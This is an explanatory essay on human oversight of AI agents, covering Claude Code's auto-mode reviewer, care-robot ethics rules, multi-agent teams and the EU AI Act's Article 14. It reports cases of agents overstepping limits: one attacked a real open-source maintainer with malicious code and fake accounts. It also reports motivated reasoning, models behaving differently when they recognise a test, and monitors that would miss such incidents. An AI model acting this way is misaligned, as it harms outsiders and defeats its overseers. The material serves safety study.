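Anthropic was testing its own product, and a reviewer that interrupts users less makes that product more attractive. The published results leave out how often the testers and the reviewer stopped harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to attack auto mode with simulated threats, and auto mode stopped most or all of their attempts.

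Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But they had chosen which mode to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

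### False alarms and missed dangers

The error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 include false alarms, and they show that the reviewer's second stage reduces one kind of error but increases another.

| Actions reviewed | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
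| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. With an average of ten actions per instruction, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would mean nearly one wrong block per instruction. At 0.4%, there is about one for every 25 instructions. Reducing false alarms also improves safety, because people who are constantly interrupted turn the checks off.

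The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses among 52 real actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which includes the 11% that the reviewer missed in the later study with testers. The two tests also differ in difficulty, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while the real actions came from an agent that was trying to help and went too far.

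In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer might wrongly treat this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but none of the changes did more good than harm.

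Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that careful checkers are rare, but they may be more common among people who maintain bank or hospital systems.

### Do people judge plans better than single commands?

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic says users scrutinise plans more often. This is plausible, since a permission prompt interrupts work in progress and the command may take expertise to understand. In a separate study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people mostly decide what to build and let the agent decide how, so a plan is closer to the part of the work they want to control.

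But plans may simply need more changes. A plan contains many choices, and a user who dislikes one of them has a reason to send back the whole plan. Suppose users object to each choice in a plan as rarely as they refuse a command, 3% of the time. For a plan with 16 independent choices, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

So people could reject 39% of plans even if they judged each choice in a plan no more critically than they judge a command. Rejecting a plan is also a normal part of planning, since the option is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change.

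A randomised trial suggests that people also defer to agents on larger choices. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to evaluate a policy using data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make choices such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip secretly set which of two reasonable options the agent would favour.

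The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's influence on their final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Stephen Turner points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore won't reveal its full influence.

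Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, because both options were defensible and the agent gave honest arguments. The analysts might have rejected a bad option. But the result makes it hard to treat the 39% rejection rate as proof of independent judgement. The most direct test would be to plant a serious flaw in some plans and count how many users notice it.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

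Plans matter more if nobody watches the agent carry them out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agents' reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it.

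This was because they gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards, and found it hard to correct an agent partway through. One developer said it was usually necessary to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the results was often quick too. Several developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan said. Some relied on test results instead of reading the code, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. Others were stricter. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would ask exactly how the code behaved.

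Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check. That seems fair for a prototype that a developer can throw away. The assumption about plans is riskier, because approving a plan in Claude Code can also switch the session to auto mode. The user may then judge nothing else until the work is finished, by which time the agent may have done something that isn't in the plan.

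The study is small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have improved since 2025 and now take on much longer tasks, so watching them in real time has probably become even less practical, but the interviews can't confirm this.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The problem could get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, so they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which a more reliable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

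Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions accordingly. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the training could favour plans with those qualities over sound ones, even if no one intends it.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. A drop from 17% to 5% within one session may disappear after a night's sleep, whereas developers would lose skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other uses of AI and automation, and on developers' own accounts. A good test would follow developers for a year and compare how well heavy and light users of agents find errors in code they didn't write.

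Their remedies include changes to the software and to the workplace:

- Software could ask users to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, and group related changes so that users can judge them together.
- Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work, and give reviewers a break or a different task when they miss one.
- Employers could also schedule regular work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval.

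Planted errors seem the most useful of these because they measure whether review works. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea, and an employer could repeat the experiment with staff responsible for real systems. But such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people have to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tired people won't read the explanations, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

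Auto mode could make users better or worse at reviewing commands. It removes most of the routine prompts that cause fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for matters that don't need human judgement. But users who see few commands may forget how to assess one, yet they must still judge the cases in which the reviewer keeps blocking the agent. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by planting dangerous commands among the rare prompts that auto mode users still see.

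### A dangerous command and a wrong one

The automatic reviewer mainly judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Some of its rules, such as the one against deleting jobs the agent didn't start, protect other people. But under most rules the user's consent is enough for approval, even when the action would harm someone else.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example of the hospital's donation appeal tries to send the names of the patients with depression to the fundraising office. The default rules check whether the administrator authorised sharing those details with that office, but don't consider whether the patients consented.

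The hospital could add its own rule against using treatment records for fundraising, since organisations write the reviewer's extra rules in ordinary language. The reviewer might well apply this advance rule correctly, because the administrator's request states the purpose. But Anthropic's published error rates don't cover rules of this kind, and someone at the hospital would have to think of the problem first.

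Other wrongs never reach the reviewer. Suppose a landlord asks Claude Code to write a program that ranks people who apply for a flat and marks down anyone with a foreign-sounding name. Writing it only requires editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The model that runs the agent may refuse, but if it doesn't, no one except the landlord has a chance to object.

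## Ethical rules and judgement built into the system

A system with its own ethical judgement wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer. Engineers have tried to build one in two ways, by giving a machine explicit rules and by training a language model to make ethical judgements. Rules are fast and predictable, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of. A trained model can respond to new situations, but it doesn't always apply its judgement.

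### From armed robots to care robots

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It sat between the weapon and the software that chose a target. Arkin turned parts of the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement into conditions that a program could check. The robot could fire only if its orders required it and no rule prohibited it. The governor also weighed the expected harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission to fire because a rule protected such places.

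That rule is easy to apply once the drone has recognised the cemetery. Critics such as Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, argued that sensors couldn't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and the most important rules depend on that distinction. Cruise's taxi failed for a similar reason. Its software followed a sensible rule but hadn't detected the woman under the car.

The same basic design now appears in healthcare. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that looks after patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns the rules cover. Each rule sets out what the robot should normally do in some situation, then lists the exceptions.

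### One rule, from words to action

One rule concerns privacy. If someone asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking has no authority to see it. In those cases, it withholds the data and explains why.

Suppose a patient's brother asks the robot how much exercise she did today, and she hasn't agreed to share her data.

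1. A monitoring program turns what the robot has perceived into yes-or-no conditions. Someone has asked for data (yes), and the patient has consented (no).
2. A separate program, the enforcer, checks these conditions against the rules. The exception applies, so it orders the robot to withhold the data and explain why.
3. Another program turns the order into tasks, such as speaking a sentence. The robot carries these out in place of whatever it had planned.

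The enforcer only overrides the robot's plans, so the software that makes the plans can work in any way, including by machine learning.

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations with random conditions and worked out beforehand what the rules required in each. The enforcer gave the right orders every time. An order took 76 milliseconds on average to reach the robot and never more than 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that average, and passing messages and other processing took the rest. The evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The care robot has only 23 clauses, and evaluating about 300 took less than 300 milliseconds.

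This is faster than any human reviewer, including Waymo's remote helpers. However, the perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules, because the expected answers came from the same rules. The tests also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to work out whether a patient had consented or was in pain. In a separate demonstration, a real humanoid robot followed a rule about exercise sessions, but this prototype couldn't yet handle time limits.

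### What the rules miss

The exercise rule shows how a carefully written rule can go wrong. If a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. It has three exceptions:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than planned, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

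The program goes through the exceptions in order and stops at the first one that doesn't apply. Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then hurts a knee. The exception for too few repetitions doesn't apply, so the program never reaches the one about physical problems, and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to stop the robot from calling a nurse whenever a patient lacks motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. That division is reasonable, but someone reading the rule in plain words would probably expect it to protect the patient with the knee injury.

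Rules can also conflict. The software can check for contradictory orders, such as opening and closing a door at the same time, but it can't settle a conflict between values. The people who write the rules settle those conflicts when they write the exceptions. For example, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and calls a nurse to take over.

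De Sanctis and colleagues give the patient less choice at mealtimes. If a patient asks for food outside their diet, the robot explains why they should keep to it and delivers the planned meal anyway. It offers different food only if the patient's exercise results allow it or the patient is particularly distressed, and that food must still fit the diet. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that this takes away some of the patient's autonomy and dignity. Adults are normally free to ignore dietary advice, so a clinical ethicist might well have put the patient's choice first. The rule is an ethical decision made in advance, like a do-not-resuscitate order, but the people who wrote it have never met the patient.

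Interviews with four experts improved the rules. One expert noticed that no rule covered a patient who complains of being tired, and by the fourth interview the suggestions were minor. But all four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. A nurse or a patient might have raised different problems.

The program also cannot detect a missing rule. De Sanctis and colleagues count the robot's behaviour as ethical when no rule requires a correction, provided the rules are complete. Only people can judge whether they are. The privacy rule, for instance, has no condition about what the data will be used for. If a patient had consented to sharing her records and an authorised manager wanted them for a donation appeal, the robot would hand them over.

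### Training a model to judge for itself

A language model can respond to cases that no written rule covers. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a published document it calls a constitution. The document explains the values the company wants the model to have, sets a few absolute limits and leaves most decisions to the model's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. These documents are more like a professional code of ethics than the care robot's rules.

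Models can give respectable ethical advice. In 2024, Michael Balas and colleagues had six ethicists rate the advice of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on eight medical cases. The advice averaged 4.1 out of 5, scoring highest on clarity and lowest on depth and acceptability, at 3.8 each. The ethicists thought GPT-4 identified the key issues but missed nuances and misapplied some principles. They had no human consultant's advice to compare it with. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

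Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. But people may rate advice highly because it is well written, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o's advice was right.

In both studies, the researchers gave the model a dilemma that someone had already recognised and described. In hospitals, recognising the ethical question is often the hardest part of a consultation, and an agent in the middle of a task has to do it without help.

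### The incident at the AI Security Institute

The best evidence on whether agents do this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents in ten of these runs also acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

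In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

The maintainer's review came in time because the malicious code couldn't enter the project without approval. But AISI's staff learned of the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise in real time, and is now introducing one.

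The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI (2026) has since stressed that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

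### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have relied on just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they let the model continue the task and separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

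With about four added details about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the added information changed its answers but not its conduct. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays, which is still a poor record for an explicit order.

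Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

In this sense, a model has a judgement if it gives a sound answer when asked. The judgement can affect an action only if something prompts it beforehand and the answer can stop the action. When researchers ask directly, their question is the prompt and an honest answer carries no penalty, but during a task the model has to start the check itself, and an honest answer may mean failing the task.

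Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These figures could be too low, because written reasoning may not include everything a model takes into account.

Raising the question wasn't always enough either. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was a real person, it often gave bad reasons for thinking they were part of the exercise. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects do too. The researchers catalogued 15 types of bad reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but had no access to the training data to check.

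Asking the model more often may not help. In one set of replays, the researchers asked Mythos 5 a question about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking tasks to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

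| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models suggest that better training can improve a model's conduct. But those models were much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, so they might act differently outside a test. A rate of zero also doesn't always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles, rather than harm to others, as its reason for not attacking.

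All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where an agent has reason to expect simulated targets. The same inconsistency has appeared in at least one other setting. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business and made excuses for it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

### When nobody in a team is responsible

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, and each may do its own part properly while none checks the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that across 12 tasks, teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical standards less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for causes and remedies.

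In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average cost would be

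(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to trade patients' lives against money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a team of nine agents than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

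Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed sick patients. These differences statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. The table gives the average change across five models, compared with an ordinary team.

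| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety requirements | +15.2 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | +31.8 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points |

Only the combination of a safety lead and written requirements worked reliably across models. Having agents review each other's work didn't work reliably, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The safety lead may have done better because it could change any part of the program, whereas a reviewer could only send back one agent's work.

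The written requirements seem to have helped in a different way. They made agents choose more cautiously but didn't make them test more often.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender meant to attract readers without spreading misinformation. The combination again worked best, but the safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Only Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap there, and with that model, teams with an added independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

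The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as the standard, though that choice may not be right. A program that treated every patient for sepsis would catch every case but give many people treatment they didn't need.

### Is a system's check on itself a review?

The care robot's enforcer counts as ethical review because it is a separate program with no part in the robot's planning. But people made the ethical judgement when they wrote the rules, and the enforcer only checks whether each rule's conditions are met.

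When a model judges its own plan, the judgement isn't independent. In the replays, the drive to finish the task seems to have shaped both the plan and the model's judgement of it, so the judgement was unlikely to correct the plan.

Self-restraint is still valuable. In the 100 simulated tasks, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always held back without a reviewer, and their main stated reasons were harm to others or the limits of the task. Such restraint can also prevent wrongs that no reviewer sees, such as the landlord's discriminatory program.

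A fresh copy of the same model can partly substitute for an independent judge. Anthropic examined a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't worked on the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system. The model was therefore capable of better judgement than it showed during the task.

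The second judge's verdict also depends on what it is shown. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught this incident. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would have missed it, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code doesn't see the agent's explanations, and it would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth.

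A copy used to review a model's actions may share the model's blind spots, since both have the same training. Researchers could measure this by planting harmful actions in long tasks and comparing how many the acting model, a fresh copy and another company's model would stop. The planted actions should include ordinary wrongs, such as using patients' records for fundraising, because a reviewer that recognises an attack on a stranger's computer may still miss them.

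## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Most companies have decided for themselves how people check their AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will partly limit that choice from December 2027 by requiring that people be able to oversee certain "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are running. Supporters hope this duty will make AI systems safer. Critics of such rules expect them to create false reassurance and to provide someone convenient to blame.

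### What Article 14 requires

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
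- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Under a separate article, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*).

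Article 14 mostly requires that human overseers have certain abilities, and it doesn't set how often or how quickly they should intervene. It does require a specific check for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in camera footage. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

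### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act lists eight areas of use, including recruitment, education and the courts. The regulated products include medical devices.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents fall under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists no high-risk trigger for ordinary coding agents. Driverless cars come under separate EU vehicle law. Article 14 therefore won't directly govern a driverless taxi or most uses of Claude Code.

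The duty can also apply to providers of general-purpose agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an agent can count as high-risk if its provider advertises it for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company that builds its own agent to sift CVs seems to take on a provider's duties, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

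*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent whose provider keeps replacing the underlying model would probably lose this exemption quickly. The Commission can also limit the oversight duty for regulated products where other product laws protect people equally well.

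One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The standard on human oversight was still in development.

### How oversight differs from ethical review

The human oversight required by Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so oversight can overlap with ethical review, as when an overseer stops an agent from rejecting older applicants because of their age.

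But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to ask whether an action is right. An overseer could look only for malfunctions and never consider whether a properly working system treats people fairly. The overseer also doesn't have to be independent of the deployer, and could be the recruiter who wants to fill the vacancy quickly. The article gives applicants no way to start a review, whereas patients in most US hospitals can formally request an ethics consultation.

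The EU's official ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, give the Commission policy recommendations, as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* page explains. They don't review individual decisions. In November 2026, the group joined the Commission's chief scientific advisers in calling for "meaningful human oversight". DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that they also wanted stronger safeguards for AI that is highly autonomous or has effects that are hard to reverse.

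### A recruitment agent under three readings

Suppose a company uses an agent to read CVs, rank job applicants, invite some to interviews and email rejections to the rest. In an hour, the agent handles 60 applications in 300 steps and rejects 50 people. This is clearly a high-risk use, but the law leaves room for different views of what oversight should involve.

One person approving every step would have 12 seconds for each. Requiring approval only for rejections would be more sensible, but at three minutes per CV, it would take two and a half hours of work for every hour the agent runs. Reading all 60 CVs without the agent would take three hours, so the company would save little. Reviewers who hurried would save more time but might soon approve almost everything, as users of coding agents do.

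Article 14 probably doesn't require people to confirm the results of every high-risk system. It explicitly requires this for biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers didn't intend a general requirement.

**Supervising with the power to stop.** Here, an overseer watches the overall results. Suppose the agent starts to reject everyone with a career gap, including parents returning to work. No single rejection looks odd, because the agent normally rejects five applicants out of six. If people with gaps are as well qualified as the others, the chance that it would normally reject 17 of them in a row is

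(5/6)^17 ≈ 0.045

A run of 17 is therefore a reasonable point to raise an alarm. If 12 applicants an hour have gaps, a run that long takes about 85 minutes, and by then the agent has wrongly rejected about three people. A stop button can't recall their rejection emails, but if the company holds all rejections for a day, the overseer can still correct the wrong ones.

This method only finds patterns that someone has decided to track, and tracking more of them produces more false alarms. With 20 groups, there is about a 60% chance that at least one would have its first 17 applicants all rejected by luck alone.

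The head of recruitment could write down beforehand what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which values matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. These limits could, for example, require the agent to ignore career gaps and to pass any application that mentions a disability to a person. Staff would then inspect a sample of its decisions every week and revise the limits.

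Written limits alone probably wouldn't comply with Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, including by stopping it. The best arrangement would combine them with a delay before rejections go out and an overseer who can stop the agent and personally decides the cases the agent refers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, and Nannini and colleagues report that no official guidance specifically on agents existed in early 2026.

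### The argument that oversight duties are symbolic

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made an influential case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them.
2. The policies assume that they can.
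3. Requiring oversight therefore makes flawed systems seem acceptable without fixing them.
4. When a system causes harm, its developers and the officials who chose it can shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

The evidence for the first premise is strong when people have to spot rare errors in a fast stream of decisions, as in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The premise is weaker when decisions are slow and the overseer has plenty of information.

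The second premise partly fits Article 14. The provider must help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. However, the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A strict regulator could read this as requiring evidence that they can, while a lenient one might accept a training certificate and a stop button, in which case Green would be right.

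The third premise applies less to the AI Act than to some other laws. The EU's data protection law restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives a company a reason to add a person who merely approves them. Under the AI Act, adding a person doesn't change a system's high-risk status, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the Commission's draft. The system must still meet the other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Even so, a buyer could easily take an overseer's presence as proof that the system is fair.

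Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case. This would count as ethical review before deployment, and it is compatible with a strict reading of Article 14.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, human operators can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure, even when they had little control over the system.

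One example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

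The driver was at fault, so this isn't pure scapegoating. But Uber had given one person the monotonous job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people are known to lose concentration in such jobs.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which are usually organisations. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that when staff start to rubber-stamp an AI system's proposals, the regulated organisation remains responsible for countering this through training and better procedures. An overseer who misses a bad decision could still lose their job or face a claim under other laws. A company might also find it easier to discipline one recruiter than to admit that nobody could have done the job properly.

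Holding only the deployer responsible has problems too. Reed and colleagues point out that the organisation using an AI system may not know about risks its developer created, and that an autonomous system weakens the link between control and responsibility. They want regulation to cover everyone who shapes the risk, while the user remains primarily responsible.

### Could the duty force a redesign?

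One reply to Green is that Article 14 regulates the design of the system as well as the person watching it. If nobody can oversee a recruitment agent effectively at 300 steps an hour, its provider has to change the agent. The provider could delay rejections, group similar cases or make the agent wait when its confidence is low, all of which would help even a mediocre overseer.

The duty could keep some agents off the market. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Baum and colleagues also think companies should postpone high-risk uses of agents that nobody can oversee properly, but they don't settle whether going ahead would break the law.

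This reply is plausible but untested, because the duty doesn't apply yet. Providers also have some room to resist, because they first assess whether their own system is high-risk, and the article requires built-in measures only when these are "technically feasible". Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

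The duty's effect depends largely on how regulators check compliance, the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). If regulators only check that a stop button exists, providers have little reason to redesign anything. Regulators could instead insert unfair rejections into the agent's output and measure how many the overseers catch before the emails go out. Providers that expected such a test would have to design for it.

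### Oversight before the agent acts

Another reply is that people can exercise oversight before an agent acts, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns often reveals harm too late. People should therefore also set the terms on which the agent acts, inspect the results and revise the terms.

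Their main example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research group's leader. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students. The leader cares about supervising them and would object, yet she could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern. She can see it by reviewing the whole week, and can then tell the agent to give students priority.

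This is a good answer to the first premise of Green's argument, because it gives people a task they can do at their own pace. The terms are a kind of advance rule, but they can include general values as well as precise instructions. Baum and colleagues don't want the terms to replace intervention while the agent is working. The terms should specify when the agent must stop and involve a person.

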